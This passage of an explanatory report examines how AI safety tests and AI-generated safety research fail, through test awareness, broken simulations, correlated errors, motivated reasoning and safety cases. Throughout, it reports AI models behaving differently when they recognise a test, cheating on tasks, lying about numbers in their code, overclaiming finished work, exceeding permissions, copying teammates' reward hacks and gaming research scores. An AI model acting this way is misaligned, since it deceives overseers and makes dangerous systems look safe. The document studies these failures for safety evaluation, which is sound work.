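A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. The 43% figure from Anthropic's own audit counts only cases where test awareness shaped a choice. It doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of either.

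A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. Peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task on which Claude models tend to cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds more widely, a test that the model can recognise as a test could understate Fable 5.2's cheating rate by a factor of almost five.

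Many tests are easy to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Often the format, such as an exam-style question, revealed the test. The researchers' simulated conversations scored close to real ones on all three of their measures of test awareness. Realistic tests therefore look like a good way to check for everyday misbehaviour. They are harder to build for a catastrophe, because there are few or no real conversations to copy.

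Positive controls are also weaker when a model can recognize that it is being tested. If the new model notices the test and the reference model doesn't, the test will detect the danger more reliably in the reference model than in the new one, and the developer will put too much trust in a clean result.

AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests after the July incident, but they disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum. The models may have had better training, or they may have detected that they were being tested. Both explanations predict clean transcripts, so collecting more of the same kind won't settle the disagreement. Testers would have to vary how recognisable the test is and see whether the behaviour changes.

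### Danger findings can be wrong too

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that the researcher Luca Righetti holds the opposite view, that it is harder to show that a danger is present than that it is absent. A model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology, for instance, may be far from able to help a novice make a weapon.

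Righetti is right about tests that are easier than the real task, provided that the testers try hard enough and the model doesn't hold back. If a model can't answer the textbook questions, it presumably can't guide someone through the laboratory work. The most practical way to show that a danger is absent may be to find something easier that the danger requires and show that the model can't do it. This method stops working once models pass the easier tests, which is roughly what happened when Opus 4.6's benchmark scores became too high to rule out automated AI research.

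A broken test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the four incidents Anthropic found, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. The break-ins were real, but they are much weaker evidence that Claude would knowingly attack a real company than a reader of the bare facts might think.

For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran AISI's exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

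*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that gaps in testing "create uncertainty" but don't prove that a hidden capability exists. A developer that can't rule out a danger may have good reason to keep a precaution, but it shouldn't report that it has found one.

False alarms are usually easier to investigate than false reassurance, because the reviewer has a particular transcript to examine. They can read it, fix the suspected fault and run the test again. To check a clean result, the reviewer has to examine the whole search, including the prompts, the tools, the grading and whether the model recognised the test. Even so, a reviewer can easily dismiss a real danger as a fault in the test. When peralice skimmed the few runs that an automatic grader had flagged as cheating by Fable 5.2, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to have a bug. A closer look showed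 that the model had lied about the numbers in its own code.

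## How do AI-generated findings of safety go wrong?

An AI system that designs a test, runs it and writes up the result can add its own mistakes to any faults in the test. Reviewers easily catch some of these mistakes, such as code that doesn't run, but the dangerous ones leave a result that looks right.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that such mistakes could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with confidence. They examine a plan for automating alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their makers intend. Today's models would do much of the research on whether the next model is safe, that model would help to study its successor, and so on. At each step, someone would combine the research into an overall safety assessment, which would estimate how likely the new model is to be secretly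 pursuing goals of its own. If the estimate were low enough, the developer would put the model to work.

The authors worry that this research could seem to succeed but contain a serious mistake that nobody notices. They set aside the case where it finds no way to make the next model safe, because then everyone at least knows that it has failed. They also assume that no model sabotages the research, though sabotage would make all the problems below worse.

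### Judgements that are hard to check

Some research tasks have a clear test of success. Experts will usually agree on whether a mathematical proof is valid, for example. Other tasks are "fuzzy", meaning they have no clear criteria. People can still judge many fuzzy tasks well. It is hard to define exactly what makes a photograph show a bus, but people can easily see whether it does. The argument is about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, so that asking more people doesn't help. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

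Safety research depends on judgements of this kind. Researchers cannot safely test a powerful model by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they have to measure something else, such as its honesty in a test or the behaviour of a weaker model, and judge how much that reveals about the model in real use. Routine work involves similar choices. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) that searches for bad behaviour has to choose what to look for, how to read an unclear transcript and what to put in the summary. The pathologists who classified the dioxin slides had to make the same sort of choices.

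Human researchers make these mistakes too, and in most sciences later experiments correct them. But a developer that relies on a mistaken safety assessment may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. This concern is strongest for irreversible decisions. A developer that loosens a filter slightly and watches what gets through can probably correct a mistake within days.

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI mistakes may be harder to spot than human ones. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that people don't notice. Models also make mistakes that a human researcher probably wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a test for hidden goals "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce so much research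 that reviewers have to hurry, and the links between results become hard to trace. Some of their arguments may eventually rely on concepts that people can't understand. Copies of one model also share their training, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Audits with tens of thousands of transcripts show that reviewers are already short of time, but arguments beyond human understanding are still a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI research that has passed human review could contain more errors than human research, but they don't measure whether it does.

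### Ten papers, one assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if each study behind it is sound within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers, each with evidence that a new model is safe. The danger is correlated errors, mistakes that tend to occur together because their sources share a cause.

To put invented numbers on their example, suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, that this theory has a 5% chance of being false, and that all ten papers are wrong if the theory is false. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least 5%, about half a million times higher.

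This can happen without any of the papers looking worse. Each can still have a 20% chance of being wrong, with 5 percentage points coming from the shared theory and 15 from its own faults. A reviewer could judge each paper correctly on its own and still badly underestimate the chance that they are all wrong. Ten more papers based on the same theory wouldn't help, because the chance that all twenty are wrong would still be at least 5%.

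In the earlier worked example, 2% of models were dangerous and the developer could relax the precaution only if the chance of danger was below 0.1%. Suppose the papers would have called any model safe if their shared theory were false. Then, if it is false, they provide no information and the chance of danger stays at 2%. A 5% chance that the theory is false therefore keeps the overall chance of danger at about 0.1% (5% of 2%), however many papers the agents write. One good test of the theory would help the developer more than additional papers.

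It can only do that if it knows that the papers share the theory. Some links are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique to read a model's internal states. Links that come from the agents' shared training or the human reviewers' shared biases are harder to see. A developer could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, which would be easier to combine, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). People who write safety cases sometimes map how their pieces of evidence depend on one another, though such a map helps only with links that somebody has thought of.

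### How often models cheat and overclaim

Developers measure how often models cheat on tasks and how often they claim to have finished work that isn't done, since either could produce false findings. One test is to set an impossible task, which a model can pass only by cheating and can't truthfully claim to have completed. Bowkis and colleagues cite results from two 2026 system cards for impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, most of which has an honest solution, but safety researchers do sometimes ask for things that can't be done.

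Newer models do much better on such tests. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their permissions when they face a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its public safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covers a December report that also found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

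Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who investigated an earlier incident that had informed OpenAI's test, as saying that a fall from a high rate to roughly zero suggests "papering over specific problems" without solving the underlying one. When UK AISI tested Astra in its own simulation of that summer's incidents, the model did go outside its permitted limits. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

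Fable 5.2 shows a similar pattern. On a benchmark that peralice helped to build, it cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. It hardly cheated in most of the benchmark's environments. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice tentatively thought it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5. The improvements are probably real for the behaviour that developers test, but it is much less certain how far they extend to other work. A finding that a model no longer cheats would itself relax precautions around AI-generated research.

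### Cheating that spreads

Most of these tests examine one agent at a time, but agents often work in teams and read one another's results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested the effect of this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code that passed the faulty test.

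Most of the main figures come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of members' work, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Once the record showed that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw this cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

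Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Even a rejected cheat showed them code that worked. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheats after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

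This is another reason not to count agreement among agents as independent evidence. If ten agents test a model and one finds an improper way to pass a broken check, the other nine may copy it, producing ten matching results.

How far cheating spreads depends heavily on the model and the setup. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the results don't show how often this happens in real safety research.

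### What automated researchers have done so far

Anthropic has tested AI agents as alignment researchers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, that looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are.

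The score was the share of a performance gap that the strong model recovered. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and training on correct answers would bring the strong model to 80%, a strong model that gets 75% scores 0.75. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

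The agents also tried to game the score. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, which made the teacher irrelevant. Others ran code to see whether it worked, when the task was to predict this with the teacher's help. Some trained the same model many times with different random starting points and kept the luckiest version. Some worked out correct answers by changing one guess at a time and watching the score. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Some shortcuts also worked on a second set of questions, which the researchers had made different partly to expose such shortcuts.

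The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, so the 0.97 stands, but it was a poor guide to how well the method would work elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on new coding tasks, which was still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, which could have been chance, though the team suspected that its trial had been too simple. It would have been a mistake to conclude from the 0.97 that the method was ready for real models.

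### Does an objective benchmark remove the danger?

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reply to Bowkis and colleagues, arguing that their project is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works".

Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small models out of ten failings, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failing, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. The researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents didn't know about, in simulated conversations and on larger models. On the hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failings. The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced human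 researchers on all seven failings the humans had worked on, although the humans had no chance to revise their ideas.

The reply is partly right. A score can settle whether a method improved a model on a particular benchmark, and the hidden benchmark makes it harder for an agent to succeed by a trick. But people still had to decide that these benchmarks measure deception or flattery. They approved each one after inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand, and on some benchmarks an AI model grades the answers. The fallible human judgement comes earlier, which helps because people can examine a benchmark carefully before they have a result they would like to believe. But a flaw in the benchmark affects every method the agents test on it.

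The study's check for side effects shows how such a judgement can matter. The researchers wanted to reject any fix that damaged a model's general abilities, so they compared its scores on three standard tests before and after training. Because the tests were short, a fix failed only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on the instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet every method passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". If training had no effect on this ability, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand. The true odds are less extreme, because the comparisons shared the same prompts and some shared a starting model, but the decline is probably real. A reader who learned only that all ten methods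 passed could easily conclude that there was no decline.

Picking the best of many attempts also makes a method look better than it is. If 150 methods have no effect and chance typically moves a score by 3 points, the best of them will look about 8 points better than doing nothing. Chen and colleagues note that this inflates their winners' scores, since each winner is the best of roughly 150. Their hidden benchmark mostly corrects for the inflation, because the agents couldn't select methods for lucky scores on it.

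Monitoring software flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, and none of those was the method the researchers reported for a failing. That rate is low, but Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the flagged cases, so the checker may share the researchers' blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents cannot work this way on dangers for which no benchmark exists. Given these limits, they disagree with Bowkis and colleagues less than the reply first suggests. A benchmark makes it easier to check whether a known problem has shrunk, but someone still has to judge whether the model is safe.

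### The case that automation can be safe enough

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He sorts research by how people check it. Sometimes they only need to see whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data, its predictions come true and the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, they mostly have to think about it, and humanity's record there is much weaker. He argues that much alignment research is normal science, which people are fairly good at evaluating. Automated researchers could do an enormous amount of it, including experiments on how to check AI work, and the results would help people automate the conceptual part.

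He also points out that other industries need ways to check AI research and will work hard to find them, though their stakes may be lower and their solutions may come too late. People don't have to hand over control, either. They can evaluate the work as it appears and step in when they see a problem.

He thinks refusing to automate safety research is also risky. If AI speeds up the development of more capable models while safety still depends on slow and scarce human researchers, those researchers may run out of time. Delaying all AI-generated safety research for review would add to this problem, which is a reason to limit close review to findings that someone wants to act on.

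Carlsmith's main disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is about the last step, from experimental results to a conclusion about safety. Running an experiment on a model is normal science, but deciding that forty experiments make the model safe to release is closer to conceptual research, because nobody can safely test the conclusion. Carlsmith hopes that automated research will produce better tools for such decisions. Bowkis and colleagues reply that current proposals break a hard judgement into easier ones but have no good way to recombine the answers when those answers share the same uncertainty. Carlsmith's optimism seems justified for the experiments, so reviewers with limited time should spend more of it on the step from the results to the conclusion.

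### Do the errors lean towards reassurance?

Frequent errors are a reason to check AI-generated research carefully whatever it concludes. The stakes alone could justify extra scrutiny of findings that would relax safety precautions, but the case would be stronger if AI errors understated dangers more often than they overstated them.

When the target is a safety score, cheating by AI agents tends to make the model look safer than it is. In 26 of the 39 confirmed cheats in the August study, the agent re-ran the same model to try to get a better score by chance. An agent that falsely claims to have fixed a filter or finished a set of tests also makes a system look safer than it is.

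But these agents were exaggerating their success, which is not always the same as exaggerating safety. If an agent asked to find a way around a filter overclaims, it produces a false alarm. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 overestimates how new minor variations on existing work are. This could make a weak safety method look like a breakthrough, or an old hazard look like a new one. Whether the error overstates safety or danger probably depends on what the developer asked for.

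Real incidents are weaker evidence than they seem, because a list of known mistakes will contain too few false alarms. AI agents carried out the search that missed Claude's fourth break-in, and Anthropic discovered the gap only while gathering transcripts for METR. In September 2026, after the incidents came to light, Anthropic also raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Both corrections replaced a reassuring conclusion with a more worrying one, but people tend to discover false reassurance when something goes wrong, while a false alarm can leave a needless precaution in place for years without anyone looking into it.

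None of these studies directly compares how often AI agents miss real dangers with how often they report false ones. A study could do so by giving agents evidence about models already known to be dangerous or safe, in equal numbers. The study would tell some agents to show that the model is safe, some to show that it is dangerous, and some simply to find out. If the agents with neutral instructions missed real dangers more often than they reported false ones, the bias toward finding safety would come from the agents' underlying models. If the errors depended on the instructions, developers could reduce the bias by changing how they assign the work.

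## How do people's interests bias their judgement of reassuring results?

Many of the people who decide what to ask an AI agent for, and whether to believe its reports, have a stake in the answer. A developer that accepts a finding that its model is safe can release the model sooner and with fewer safeguards. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more leniently when one wants its conclusion to be true, and it doesn't require dishonesty or a financial interest. The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) counted any wish about the outcome of the reasoning as a motive, which includes the hope of having been right all along.

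### Looking harder at bad news

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave people what seemed to be a medical test. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. As the business writer Shawn Callahan describes the experiment, some were told that green meant they had a deficiency, and others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so the result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. The people with bad news waited longer before they accepted the result and were more likely to test themselves again.

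Checking bad news twice can be sensible, though. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* points out that a patient may seek a second opinion on a dire diagnosis because the disease is rare, not because the news is unwelcome. Most alarms about a rare danger are false, as in the earlier worked example, so a developer that sincerely thinks a danger is very unlikely has the same reason to recheck an alarm. However, the paper also reports a laboratory experiment in which people's wishes themselves biased how they accumulated evidence.

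Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, tested whether people also choose better evidence to check when they dislike a claim. They used a well-known puzzle in which four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Many people choose the 4, which can't break it, and leave out the 7. Only about a fifth get the puzzle right.

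In the first study, 44 students filled in a questionnaire that classed their emotions as either highly changeable or not. They then tested the claim that, in a sample of monks and rabbis, everyone in one of these two classes had died early. Each of four cards represented one of the men, and the students chose two to turn over. Among students who belonged to the class said to die early, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of the others. In the second study, 80 students tested stereotypes such as "all women are bad drivers". When the stereotype was negative and about the student's own group, 52% chose correctly, compared with 16% of everyone else. Only 14% chose correctly when the stereotype about their own group was flattering, so familiarity with the group doesn't explain the difference.

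Thomas Gilovich, one of the three researchers, says people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they don't. Almost any claim has some evidence for it, and almost any study has a flaw, so the question people ask often determines what they conclude.

The card puzzle closely resembles a problem in AI testing. Suppose the rule is "this test flags every dangerous model", and the cards show a dangerous model, a safe model, a flagged model and a cleared model. To check the rule, you have to find out whether the test flagged the dangerous model and whether the cleared model is dangerous. People tend to forget the cleared model, and a developer that hopes its test works has little to prompt it to check there.

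According to Dawson and colleagues, offering people money for the right answer does little to help them solve a logic puzzle about testing a claim, but wanting the claim to be false helped a great deal. A developer might therefore learn more from a reviewer who doesn't want the model cleared than from paying its own staff to be careful. However, these were small studies of students, and the researchers doubt that the students would have done any better on a more abstract puzzle afterwards.

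Experts do something similar. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, describes a 1977 study in which the psychologist Michael Mahoney asked specialists to review a manuscript whose methods were the same in every version but whose results differed. The specialists thought better of the methods when the results supported their own views. The manuscript also contained an accidental misprint that mattered technically, and reviewers who disliked the results were more likely to notice it. According to *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, scientists also accept welcome results from their own data more or less at face value, but after an unwelcome result they look for flaws in the study and recode the variables.

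One-sided checking can make errors lean towards reassurance even if the original mistakes were balanced, nobody fabricated anything and every correction was right. Suppose 100 AI-run tests give the wrong answer because of a fault, with 50 making a safe model look dangerous and 50 making a dangerous model look safe. Staff recheck only the worrying results and fix 80% of the faults there. That leaves 10 false alarms and all 50 cases of false reassurance, so five-sixths of the remaining errors are reassuring.

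### When the sponsor wants a result

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies had favourable conclusions, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would.

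The sponsored studies looked no worse on the standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly, and did better on one, keeping people unaware of who had received which treatment. A reviewer using the usual checklist would therefore have missed the difference. Medical Xpress (2017), a news site, lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including the framing of its question and the "spin" in its conclusions.

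Companies may fund products that they have good reason to think will work, which could produce some of the more favourable results without any bias. This less easily explains why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies (0.83 times as often, though only six papers examined this). Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias that standard checks can't explain.

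The review's evidence is much weaker for claims of safety, which are the closest parallel to AI findings that would relax precautions. Only four papers compared results on harms, and the estimate was so imprecise that sponsored studies could have been anywhere from a third less likely to almost three times as likely to favour the product. The review therefore doesn't establish that sponsors affect findings about harm as they do findings about benefit, though it is reasonable to suspect that they do.

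An evaluator can also favour a result without being paid for it. Lilienfeld and Jones (2008), in *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, discuss evidence that researchers' loyalties affect studies of risk assessment, including tools that predict whether an offender will reoffend. They suggest possible causes, such as leaving failures unpublished and "data massaging", but say the mechanism is unknown. People who build a test for dangerous AI abilities may likewise overrate what it can detect, even if they work for a charity.

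The evidence is less clear for people who review other people's research. In *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) were uncertain whether financial conflicts of interest are associated with a review's results. They still advised readers to be sceptical of the conclusions of reviews with such conflicts.

### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA was preparing to launch the space shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather, forecast to be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and a failed joint could destroy the shuttle. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers reversed that advice that evening over the engineers' continued objections. The next morning a joint failed and all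 seven people on board died.

Before a shuttle launch, the burden of proof was normally on those who wanted to fly, since each contractor had to certify in writing that its part was ready. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that before Challenger's last flight, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe. They could point to a bad leak of hot gas past the seals on an earlier flight, but they had no data from launches this cold. That lack of data would normally have been a reason to wait, but because the burden of proof was reversed, it left the engineers unable to make their case.

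People also interpreted the same warning differently. After the first conference call, Judson Lovingood, NASA's deputy project manager, thought Thiokol wanted a delay. Stanley Reinartz, the project manager above him, thought the company was raising questions for the right people to look into, and he decided not to take the matter to more senior managers. After seal damage came to light in 1985, the manager of the booster project had placed a formal constraint on further launches, but he had already waived it six times in a row.

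The commission found poor communication as well as poor judgement, and thought it very unlikely that those who approved the launch would have done so had they known all the facts. Challenger is famous because it ended in disaster, so the case can't show how often engineers give such warnings and turn out to be wrong. It does show that, when the evidence is unclear, managers who want to go ahead can get their way by shifting the burden of proof, without disputing any measurements.

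### A survey of sixteen people

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development as "very low". On one test, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that the model matched an entry-level researcher, but the model scored 0.613. Because most such tests are now too easy, the rating depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

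METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at "none". The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Five people initially gave an answer above the lowest one. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

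Anthropic followed up only with the five respondents who had given worrying answers, so the number of worrying answers could fall but not rise. The other eleven had no similar chance to say they had misread the question. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had been strongly pressured.

Even sixteen clear answers would have been weak support for "very low". The lowest option was a chance below 50%, so a person who thought the chance was 40% would choose the same answer as one who thought it was one in a million. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%. Staff were also told in the survey that it was a main input to the decision about the threshold, and the table with the crucial question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead staff to understate what the model could do. It doubted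 their estimates regardless of the wording, because its own trials with software developers had made it sceptical of what people say about AI's effect on their work.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a relevant field of research. It would probably have disagreed without such outside evidence.

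Motivated reasoning could explain this survey's faults, since several of them made the model look safer. But a miscounted answer may be a simple mistake. The faults came from a single survey, so they aren't independent evidence of a tendency, and anyone who reviews an argument for low risk is more likely to notice the faults that favour low risk. Anthropic had disclosed the five answers in the model's system card, and it gave METR the information that exposed the miscount. METR could show that the survey couldn't support the conclusion without knowing why the survey went wrong.

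The reviewer, METR, was also under pressure, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. The review was published without redactions, and METR wants to drop the veto arrangement in future.

### People who gain from alarm

People can also have an interest in bad news. A safety researcher who has warned of a danger for years looks prescient if it appears. Companies that sell model testing need worried clients, and a developer may gain customers if a rival has to hold back its best model. MacCoun warns that when one person accuses another of bias, the bias may be the accuser's. He was surprised to learn from surveys that most scientists with tobacco-industry funding acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer.

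People can also draw opposite lessons from the same event. MacCoun describes experiments in which people read about a breakdown in nuclear technology that had not led to a catastrophe. Opponents of the technology felt less safe afterwards, and supporters felt safer. People could similarly see an AI incident that someone catches in time as a warning of worse to come or as a sign that the safeguards work.

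A rule of extra scrutiny gives people who prefer alarming results an easy way to reject reassuring ones. Under the rule, they ask "Must I believe this?" of every finding that would relax precautions, and because no test covers every situation, they can always answer no and ask for another test. *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* describes how people stop looking for evidence when they like what they have and continue when they don't. Industry has also benefited from demanding more proof. Lead manufacturers, for example, spent decades denying a growing body of research on how toxic lead is.

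Both abuses can be equally effective. Suppose the test from the earlier worked example, which flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, gives independent results on repeated runs. A developer who keeps testing a dangerous model until the test clears it has a 65% chance of succeeding within ten runs, as does a critic who keeps testing a safe model until the test flags it. AI agents make both strategies easier, because each further run takes almost no human time.

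If the two sides agree beforehand to run the test three times and accept the majority result, the dangerous model gets through only 2.8% of the time, and the safe one fails just as rarely. Real runs would share some faults, so the improvement would be smaller. But setting the standard before anyone knows the result still limits both abuses, because neither side can choose when to stop testing.

Setting the standard of evidence in advance doesn't remove the influence of people's interests. A critic can still propose a standard that no model could meet, and a developer one that every model would, but they have to defend it before they know whom it will help. People must also keep to the standard afterwards. When Opus 4.6 scored above 0.6, Anthropic relied mainly on the survey. It was reasonable to use other evidence, since a score above 0.6 meant only that this test could no longer rule the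 ability out. But if the company had decided in advance what the survey would have to show, it would have had less room to interpret the answers.

Not every one-sided standard is a bias. MacCoun thinks some are defensible if people make the conditions for them explicit. Dawson and colleagues give the example of O. J. Simpson, who won his criminal trial but lost a civil one, where the court required less proof. The law sets those standards openly and for everyone. A developer does something similar if it demands more evidence for removing a filter than for adding one and says beforehand how much more and why, unlike a reviewer who demands more evidence only after seeing a result they dislike.

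How much harm a biased reviewer does also depends on the quality of the evidence. Dawson and colleagues report that people who want to reject a claim will usually accept it if the evidence is solid. Mixed evidence had a different effect in a 1979 experiment that MacCoun describes, in which 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups preferred the study that supported their view, regardless of its method, and both ended up with more extreme views than before. Evidence about AI safety is usually closer to mixed than solid, so good evidence alone may not persuade a hostile reviewer.

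The objection is strong against an open-ended rule that lets a reviewer keep asking for more, but weaker against putting the burden of proof on the developer, because the two sides have different powers even if their motives are equally strong. The developer owns the model, chooses most of the tests and controls what outsiders see. Outside testers depend on the developer for access, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

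### Arguing for safety or reporting the risk

Being assigned to write a safety case can itself lead people to prefer a reassuring conclusion. They have to end with a conclusion they can defend, or in the words of *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), "a compelling and defensible argument". Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that this harms the writers' judgement because they look for reasons why a model is safe. The problem is worse if the company would probably go ahead without a good safety case, since the writers are then under pressure to make the company look good. Redwood prefers a risk report that presents the strongest evidence for and against danger, including any gaps, and needn't state how high the risk is.

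The main counterargument, which Redwood raises itself, is about the burden of proof. Evidence will often be thin, and companies can hide unwelcome findings or avoid looking for them. If a company must write a safety case and fails, everyone learns that it can't show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to pause. With a risk report, they may learn only that there is no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is more favourable to safety cases and urges developers to commit to using them in deployment decisions, though it recognises that developers and regulators still need the capacity to review them effectively.

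Redwood agrees that developers should have the burden of proof, but it expects them to respond by writing bad safety cases and doubts that a bad one would provoke strong action. It also expects employees who write safety cases to be less likely to look for evidence of risk. As a compromise, it suggests putting the safety case inside the risk report, where others can criticise it.

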